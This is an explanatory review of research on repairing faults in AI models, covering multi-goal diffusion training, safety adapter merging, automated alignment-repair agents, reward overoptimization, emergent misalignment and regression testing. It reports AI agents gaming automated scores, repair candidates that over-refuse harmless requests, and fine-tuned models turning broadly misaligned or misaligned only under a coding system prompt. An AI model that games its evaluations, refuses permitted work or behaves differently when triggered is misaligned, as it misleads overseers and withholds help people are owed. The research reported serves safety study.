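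In each training iteration, the program draws prompts for every goal, generates pictures, and updates the model for one reward at a time. It then does a step of ordinary training on real pictures to limit reward hacking. It also rescales the rewards within each batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a reward with large values doesn't dominate.

Zhang and colleagues compared the joint model with three models that they had each trained on a single goal:

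| Model | Preference score (higher is better) | Object detection (higher is better) | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Preference only | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Composition only | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin tone only | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three jointly | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training for preference alone made the skin-tone imbalance worse than in the original model. Training for skin tone alone lowered both other scores. The model trained for all three goals together beat the original on every score, so these declines were avoidable, at least on these measures.

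Each single-goal model was still the best at its own task. Zhang and colleagues report that the joint model reached over 80% of the single-goal models' performance, but that figure includes what Stable Diffusion v2 could already do. Counting only improvement over Stable Diffusion v2, the joint model achieved 84% of the single-goal model's gain in preference, 77% in skin tone and 66% in composition.

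The scores in this comparison come from the same kinds of automated measure that supplied the rewards, and the paper's own results give a reason to distrust one of them, ImageReward. In the experiment that trained on preference alone, a rival method called ReFL scored 1.290 on ImageReward, against 0.845 for Zhang and colleagues' model, yet human raters preferred the pictures from Zhang and colleagues' model. Training with ReFL had led to over-detailed pictures, which ImageReward rated highly. The paper's main human comparison is part of the preference experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would also prefer the joint model.

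### Training separate adapters and merging them

If several faults interfere during training, a developer can train on each one separately and combine the results later. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *AlignGuard*, an image-safety project first called SafetyDPO. They trained one LoRA adapter for each of seven categories of harmful picture: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking and illegal content.

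A language model wrote prompts for harmful scenes and then a version of each with the harmful element removed. The image model drew both versions. No one judged the pictures, and DPO training treated the safe one as better for either prompt. The team included the safe prompts so that the model would still follow harmless requests. Without the safe prompts, both safety and picture quality were worse.

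To merge the adapters, a program runs 100 harmful prompts through each of them. For each small unit $j$ of the adapter, it counts the prompts on which each adapter $i$ responds most strongly, and calls the count $n_{ij}$. The merged adapter copies the whole unit from the winner:

$$L_{\text{merged}}^{\,j}=L_{m_j}^{\,j},\qquad m_j=\arg\max_i\, n_{ij}.$$

If the violence adapter responds most strongly to 45 prompts, the sexual-content adapter to 35 and the other five to 20 between them, the merged adapter keeps the violence adapter's unit and discards the other six. This avoids averaging updates that point in different directions. But a strong response doesn't prove that a unit matters for safety, and a category whose units are rarely kept could lose part of its fix.

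The merged adapter worked better than any single-category adapter. Automated classifiers found harmful content in 51% of the original model's pictures and in 7% after merging. The best single-category adapter, trained on hate, lowered the rate to 14% across all seven categories. It also reduced sexual content more than the adapter trained on sexual content did, to 11% compared with 16%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in pictures of both violence and self-harm.

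They also trained one adapter on the mixed data from all seven categories. The paper reports an average of 16% for this adapter, but the seven category figures in the same table row average about 20%. By either average, training on each category separately and then merging did much better than mixing the data.

The choice of merging method mattered a great deal, both for safety and for picture quality (FID):

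| Merging method | Harmful pictures | FID on ordinary prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 51% | 69.77 |
| Git Re-Basin | 30% | 69.98 |
| Task Vectors | 25% | 179.60 |
| Model Soups | 14% | 69.83 |
| TIES | 9% | 79.79 |
| AlignGuard's method | 7% | 70.96 |

Task Vectors nearly destroyed the model's ability to draw. Model Soups preserved it, but the model still produced twice as many harmful pictures as it did with AlignGuard's method. The same safety training reduced image quality more on SDXL, a larger generator, where FID (lower is better) rose from 68.90 to 75.20.

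All seven repairs are meant to keep something harmful out of the picture. Repairs to hands and to gender balance have less in common, so merging them could be harder. The experiments didn't test that combination. Human raters also didn't check whether the merged model's pictures were safe.

### Ten language-model failures, repaired separately

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported on AI agents that search by themselves for fixes to ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. The models with these failures were small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

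For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, which the agent shared with the other four before trying again. The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a second Claude model checked their code for violations.

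Each main run repaired one failure in one model. The ten successes are therefore ten separately trained models, and they don't show that one model can have all ten repairs. The runs did have to combine several measures, though, because each failure had three to five benchmarks. For benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the available improvement (the headroom) that the training achieved:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

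A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to a perfect 1. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares,

$$G=(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)^{1/n}.$$

Suppose a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. The ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is $(0.9\times0.9\times0)^{1/3}=0$. A gain of 0.6 on all three benchmarks gives 0.6 on both measures. With the geometric mean, an agent therefore can't score well while ignoring a difficult benchmark, as it could with an ordinary weighted sum. However, the geometric mean is very sensitive near zero. If the third gain were 0.01 instead of 0, the score would rise to about 0.20, even though a difference of 0.01 could easily be noise.

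Chen and colleagues tested agents that could see only one benchmark. One method against prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimized for. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). In a similar test on jailbreaks, many methods raised the score by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Developers who target one failure therefore still need to measure it in several ways.

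In the main runs, the best method for each of the ten failures also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Some repairs were only partial. For example, the best sycophancy run scored 26.4% overall, although it closed 67.7% of the gap on questions about feedback.

The training objective strongly affected that result. When the team restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, the best method for sycophancy closed 4.5% of the gap with freely constructed data and 6.0% with public data. Adding a KL term that kept the model close to its original answers raised the figure to 18.7%. These were single runs on one small model, so they don't establish a general rule, but they suggest that better examples alone may not be enough.

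People contributed very little to the fixes. In a separate comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. Automated benchmarks, rather than human raters, scored the repaired models. In further tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both interviewer and judge, using an auditing tool called Petri.

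Some agents also tried to exploit the automated scoring. A monitoring program confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. None of the 39 methods was reported as a fix.

### Ten failures in the same model

Chen and colleagues also ran two experiments in which one model had to improve on ten measures at once. They used GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both much larger than the models in the main runs. For a week, twelve agents searched for fixes to each model, and a Petri audit of 548 conversations scored every candidate.

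The ten measures in the joint runs only partly overlap with the ten failures in the main study. Both lists include deception, concealed uncertainty and sycophancy. In place of jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking and several other failures, the joint runs covered misinformation, help with harmful activities, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, child safety and emotional reliance. Their success is evidence that several conversational faults can be repaired together, but not that the ten fixes from the main study can be combined.

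The original models already behaved fairly safely on most of these measures, so an ordinary geometric mean could easily have been zero. The team used this score instead:

$$\frac{|I|}{10}\left(\prod_{i\in I}c_i\right)^{1/|I|},$$

where $I$ is the set of measures that improved. If only one measure improves, by half its available gap, the score is 0.05. If all ten improve by a fifth, it is 0.20.

This score can favour a worse model. Suppose nine measures improve by 0.4 and the tenth doesn't change. The score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the tenth also improves by 0.01, the score drops to about 0.28, because the small gain lowers the geometric mean. A measure that gets worse has the same effect as one that doesn't change, so a method could score well while making some measures worse.

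The team dealt with such damage through *release gates*, which are rules for rejecting an updated model. The gates rejected any model that did significantly worse on any of the ten measures, refused more harmless requests, produced babble, became better at recognising when it was being tested, or failed a check on general capabilities.

On the audit's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, GLM's average fell from 6.20 to 4.92 and Qwen's from 6.54 to 4.30. GLM's best accepted candidate closed 21.61% of the gap on the combined score, and Qwen's closed 38.66%. Trade-offs among the ten measures were bad enough to trigger rejection for only two of GLM's 340 scored candidates and none of Qwen's 227. Smaller losses were common, however. Among the GLM candidates, 135 got worse on the measure of help with harmful activities, and only 116 improved on all ten measures.

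The larger conflict was between safety and helpfulness. Of the 73 rejected GLM candidates, 69 had failed the over-refusal gate, as had 84 of the 90 rejected Qwen candidates. This table compares GLM's best accepted candidate with its highest-scoring rejected one, ordered by how far the rejected one was ahead:

| Measure | Gap closed, accepted | Gap closed, rejected for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
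| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Help with harmful activities | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Concealed uncertainty | 42.5% | 73.7% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Sexual content | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 14.2% | 30.2% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

The rejected model did better on nine of these ten measures, so a developer who looked only at them would choose it. Much of its advantage probably came from declining to help.

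Both winners passed the over-refusal gate very narrowly, and their measured over-refusal was slightly higher than that of the original models. Since each was the best of hundreds of candidates, it may have passed partly by chance. The judge also assessed over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations as the other measures, not on a separate set of everyday requests, so it could have missed a new tendency to refuse ordinary questions.

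### A repair of Claude Opus 4.8

The experiment closest to commercial practice used an early checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some supervised training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's later alignment training. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on an index of general capability. The agent could create training data but not change the training method.

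Chen and colleagues targeted ten failures together because fixing one can make another worse, a risk they note for consistency training. They rejected any candidate that significantly worsened one of the ten, and any that increased over-refusal or awareness of being tested. It is unclear which list of failures they used, because the paper describes them as the ten it studies but also refers to the audit from the GLM and Qwen runs.

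In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 candidates. The best candidate reached an audit score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That candidate used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, while Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

The small number of examples is impressive, but the comparison favours the new method because Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat needed data for a much broader range of behaviour. Sonnet also chose its winner by the audit score, so the 65% doesn't come from a held-out test. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, since they repaired and measured only ten failures.

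They note three further limitations of the study as a whole. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves with real users. The capability tests in the main runs covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, so a fix may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The team also did not test whether the fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

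## Why a fix for one fault changes other behaviour

Nearly all the rejected repairs of GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct made the model refuse more harmless requests. A repair can have side effects like this because two behaviours share weights, the reward leaves out something that matters, the training examples also fit a broader rule than the intended one, or training makes the model worse at things it used to do well. Several of these causes can be present in the same update, but they need different remedies.

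### Shared weights

An image model has no separate set of weights for hands, so an update that improves hands can also affect brushwork. Let $L_A$ be the loss for fault A and $L_B$ the loss for fault B, with lower values better. The gradient $\nabla L_A$ lists how steeply A's loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on A moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_A$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and B's loss then changes by about

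$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B.$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If the sum is negative, the gradients conflict, and a step that repairs A makes B worse.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $\nabla L_A=(3,1)$, $\nabla L_B=(-1,1)$ and $\eta=0.1$. The gradients' dot product is −3 + 1 = −2, so a step on A alone raises B's loss by 0.2 and lowers A's by 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1.0. If the developer trains on both faults and adds the gradients, the sum is (2, 2), so A's loss falls by 0.8 and B's doesn't change.

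Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method, PCGrad, that removes the conflict before adding. When two gradients conflict, it subtracts from each one the part that points against the other:

$$g_A' = g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B .$$

In the example, PCGrad changes A's gradient to (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2), which happens to equal the plain sum of the two original gradients. It also changes B's gradient to (−0.4, 1.2), then adds the two adjusted gradients.

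| Training step | Combined gradient | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A alone | (3, 1) | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Sum of both gradients | (2, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (1.6, 3.2) | −0.8 | −0.16 |

These figures are first-order approximations, which treat each loss as a straight slope, but real losses curve. Suppose B's loss bends upwards with a second derivative of 5 in every direction. The step along (2, 2) moves each weight by −0.2, so the curvature adds ½ × 5 × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.2 to B's loss, where the approximation predicted no change. Halving the learning rate would cut this increase to 0.05. The gradients also change after every step, so two faults whose gradients conflict early in training may have gradients that agree later.

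Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between two tasks' gradients does little harm unless one gradient is also much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. A training step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients indicate. They tested their method, PCGrad, on image classification, scene understanding and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, it raised performance by more than 30 percentage points over earlier approaches. None of these tests used human feedback.

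If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad reduces both to zero and training stops. With more than two tasks, the result depends on the order of the subtractions, which the program picks at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) takes this as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always be right, and criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. A more basic limit for repairs is that PCGrad can protect only behaviours that have a loss. A developer who wants to keep watercolour intact has to supply watercolour examples, because without them there is no gradient to protect.

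### An imperfect reward

Training on a single overall reward can make outputs worse if it pushes that reward too far, even when no second fault is being considered. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human raters to check every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project in place of the raters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then trained a language model against a proxy, scored its outputs with the gold model, and treated that score as the true one.

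The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score after reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5 (invented values), the gold score peaks at about 1.36, when the KL divergence is 7.4. By a divergence of 55 it has returned to zero, its starting value.

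Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores arises because choosing high-scoring answers favours those the proxy overrates by chance. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise of equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only one point above average on the gold score. This kind of noise would make the gold score rise less than the proxy score, but would not normally make it fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause. One plausible cause is drift towards outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, as with DRaFT's coffee mug.

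More data and larger proxy reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons was no better than training on them once, but training once on four times as many comparisons was substantially better. Developers can't treat 2,000 as a target, because the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, whereas human raters disagree, and the labels recorded overall quality rather than a single fault.

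The gold score at any given distance from the starting model was about the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these results well. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

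It is still unclear how much human data a developer needs to delay the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

### Learning a broader rule than intended

A model can also learn the wrong rule from accurate judgements. Suppose every harmful request in the training data mentions killing, bombs or poison, and no harmless request does. A model that refuses harmful requests and one that refuses requests containing these words will then have the same loss. The second rule may well be easier to learn, but a model that follows it will also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The remedy is to include harmless requests that contain alarming words, so that the two rules give different answers during training. AlignGuard did something similar for images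 by pairing each harmful prompt with a safe version.

A more surprising case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The training data was deliberately bad, so this was not an attempted fix, but it shows how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning can spread.

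*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, and misalignment rose on all six benchmarks. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and 13.4 on a general alignment benchmark. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment, as judged by GPT-4o, fell in all four models trained on the insecure code, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that found no such effect in Qwen3-32B.

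Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the finding from code to advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Only the models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A GPT-4o grader scored the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

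To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, had become much more active. Artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The researchers suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters in pretraining. Amplifying the character is an easy way to make bad car advice more probable, but it also makes other harmful advice more probable, such as recommending bank robbery. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found related evidence that narrow training shifts a model's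 activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions.

This matters for human feedback because raters make mistakes. Mixing subtly incorrect answers into correct health advice caused some misalignment when they made up 25% of the mixture; for code, it took 75%. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. If crowdworkers regularly reward confident falsehoods, as Hosking and colleagues' results suggest they might, a similar effect is conceivable. But these experiments used deliberately incorrect answers and did not test ordinary rater error.

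Diluting bad data with good data may also hide the problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions. But when a system prompt about coding came first, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code in the training data grew.

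A KL penalty during fine-tuning has a different drawback, because it can stop a model from learning harmless tasks. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), a model trained with this penalty scored 0 or 1 on three of the four levels of a harmless exercise. Mixing in batches of other training data left the scores on those levels between about 28 and 38. Each score came from a single run.

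### Drift and forgetting

A model can lose an ability that the new training data doesn't conflict with and no reward measures. Researchers call a severe loss *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why supervised fine-tuning seems to cause more of it than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities, even though its reward contained no KL penalty.

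The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. To examine this in a controlled setting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a tiny network to recognise clothes and to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and checked what it had forgotten about clothes. For an even digit, any even digit was a correct answer, so the network could solve the task in many ways.

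Suppose that 4 and 2 both count as correct answers for a picture of a 4, and that the starting network answers 4 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.2. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. The probabilities tend towards 0.75 for 4 and 0.25 for 2. This is the solution closest to the starting network, with a KL divergence of log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. Supervised fine-tuning on data that always gives the answer 2 produces a network that is just as accurate, but its KL divergence from the starting network is log(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

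In the tiny network, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. When the researchers wrote training labels that kept the KL divergence as small as possible, the network forgot even less after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. KL divergence would be very useful to a developer because it can be measured without a list of everything the model could do before.

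Later tests give the claim only partial support:

- Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and some clear exceptions. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on general-knowledge questions, answers from a larger model moved it further than its own correct answers did (48.4 against 39.3), yet it lost less on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6).
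- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six results for each combination of model and task.
- *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares two models that had drifted almost equally far by a different measure of distance. One had a retention ratio of 0.83, and the other 0.95.
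- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives more favourable evidence. After training on school mathematics, models' safety and helpfulness scores fell as their KL divergence from the starting model grew, and larger models lost less.

KL divergence is an average distance, so it can't capture everything that matters about a change. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially at a low KL divergence, while a large change might affect nothing of interest. KL divergence is therefore better as a warning sign than as proof that an update is safe.

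Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own current answers. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their experiments. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they generated new training answers from the current model before each pass through the data. For a human-feedback project, this suggests asking people to judge or correct the current model's outputs rather than reusing another model's answers.

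Training settings may matter just as much. In Chen and colleagues' most extreme case, supervised fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points, while reinforcement learning did not lower them. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated that comparison with other settings and found that supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused almost no forgetting. In a tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered performance on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. Chen and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate did not reach the same performance on the new task, but the comparison they report varied only the learning rate and the number of passes through the training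 data.

Choosing training settings carefully doesn't always prevent forgetting. With the settings that best balanced gains against losses, supervised fine-tuning raised scores on bar-exam questions by 23.3 points but lowered scores elsewhere by 9.9. A method that trains on the model's own answers gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4. All these experiments taught models new skills instead of repairing faults that people had judged, so the exact figures may not apply to repairs.

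Some remedies change the training data. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to words where the model is confident of one answer and the training example gives another. Leaving those words out of the training nearly eliminated the forgetting, but it could also leave the original fault in place. If a chatbot is confident that antibiotics cure colds, the remedy would skip the word that needs correcting.

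*Replay* avoids that difficulty by mixing examples that resemble the model's earlier training into the new data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports severe forgetting after ordinary LoRA training, even though LoRA leaves the original weights frozen. Combining replay with a KL penalty almost eliminated the forgetting, though the model learned the new task slightly less well. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) explains that applying the penalty to the replayed examples helps because it keeps the model's old predictions fixed on those examples while leaving it free to fit the new data. Replay also allowed a high learning rate without much forgetting, so training needed fewer steps. The pretraining pictures that Lee and colleagues used when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion served a similar purpose.

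### When one fix helps with another fault

The same mechanisms can also spread improvements. If B's gradient in the two-weight example were (1, 1), its dot product with A's gradient would be 3 + 1 = 4. A step on A alone would then lower B's loss by 0.4, even though the developer had no data about B. To keep this benefit, PCGrad does not alter gradients that agree. Agreement between gradients could explain why AlignGuard's adapter for hateful pictures reduced harmful content across all seven categories.

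Broad learning can also work in the developer's favour. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The damage being reversed also came from a recent, narrow round of training, and Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not remove other kinds of misbehaviour.

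## How a regression is detected

Just as an average over several behaviours can hide a loss in one of them, the score on a single test can hide newly broken answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly before an update and 820 afterwards. The update could have repaired 20 answers and done no damage, or it could have repaired 60 and broken 40:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
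|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

A developer who looks only at the totals will see a gain of two percentage points. To find the 40 broken answers, the developer has to keep the result for every question and compare the two versions on each one. This also works for human judgements, as long as people rate both versions on the same prompts.

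### Answers that an update breaks

In software, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to people who have learned when to trust an AI system. In its hypothetical example, a doctor uses software that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and she has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises the accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors now fall on elderly patients, and she still trusts the predictions for them.

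In another test, online workers sorted 150 objects as defective or not with advice from a simulated AI. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. The advice was right 80% of the time at first, and some workers got an update halfway through that raised this to 85%. Updates helped if they introduced no new kinds of error. Workers whose update did introduce them performed worse than workers who got no update, because they had to relearn when to trust the advice. The game was short and artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital.

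In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define a *negative flip* as a test item that a model gets right before an update and wrong after it. The negative flip rate is the share of all test items that flip this way, which is 4% in the example above. They found flips are common even when nobody is trying to change the model's behaviour. Two image classifiers with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test pictures.

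To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues trained the new classifier to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to pictures the old one had classified correctly. In one experiment, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted this approach to language models. They studied what happens when a developer replaces the underlying model, such as Llama 1 with Llama 2, and retrains the LoRA adapter that fits it to a task. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.27% of all items were negative flips.

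MUSCLE trains the new adapter further. At each token, the training program checks whether the adapter's top prediction is correct. If it is, training pulls the adapter towards the new model's probabilities, and if it isn't, towards the old model's. The results depended heavily on the update:

| Update and test | Accuracy: old, new, with MUSCLE | Negative flips: new, with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7%, 72.9%, 79.5% | 10.27%, 6.10% |
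| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8%, 78.0%, 77.9% | 3.09%, 3.33% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 30.0%, 48.2%, 50.7% | 5.88%, 4.17% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 3.4%, 30.0%, 27.0% | 2.01%, 1.97% |

The Llama result is a cut of about 40%, though some of it may reflect the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to introduce new ones. MUSCLE helped little when the old model was very weak, because that model had little worth imitating. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that imitation could carry over the old model's biases, but they did not test this. The corrections came from existing answer keys and the old model, with no human feedback.

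Newer models still have negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of several open models. Qwen3 was more accurate on average than Qwen2.5, but it named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, where Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale. Sheng and Lu divide the number of flips by the number of items the older model got right, so by their definition the update in the first table has a negative flip rate of 5% instead of 4%.

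They also tried to predict which answers would flip, using measures such as the new model's confidence and its KL divergence from the old one. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and measures of drift from the old model helped more often on harder mathematics and code, but no measure worked best for every update. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they discuss in detail, because the old model also gets some of those requests wrong. A developer therefore still needs test items with known answers or fresh human ratings.

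### Finding where the damage is concentrated

*CASPER* (2026) recommends checking for regressions in *slices*, or groups of related cases, because single items are too noisy and the overall average is too coarse. For example, suppose an update introduces 40 new mistakes on a 1,000-question test but still raises the overall average. The mistakes may not matter much if they are scattered across the test. But suppose 50 of the questions are about drug doses, and the model answered 45 of them correctly before the update. If the update breaks 20 of those answers and repairs two, the model now answers only 27 of the 50 correctly.

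Regressions can also affect qualities that a correctness score doesn't measure. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi and Da Silva, 2025) compared versions of Python-writing models on the correctness, quality and speed of their code. Fine-tuning on data from other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that covers every important use and previously observed failures. The developer reruns it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. New factual errors, weaker refusals or more biased answers count as regressions, but an answer can differ from the old one without being a regression.

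### Telling a real loss from chance

Some answers flip even when the model hasn't been updated. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, even when it always picks the most probable token. Tiny rounding errors accumulate and can change which token ranks first when the probabilities are close. A developer can roughly estimate how many flips to expect from this alone by running the old model twice on the same questions.

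To test whether the average has really changed, Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Let $b$ be the number of broken answers and $c$ the number of repaired ones. If the update made no overall difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The statistic

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

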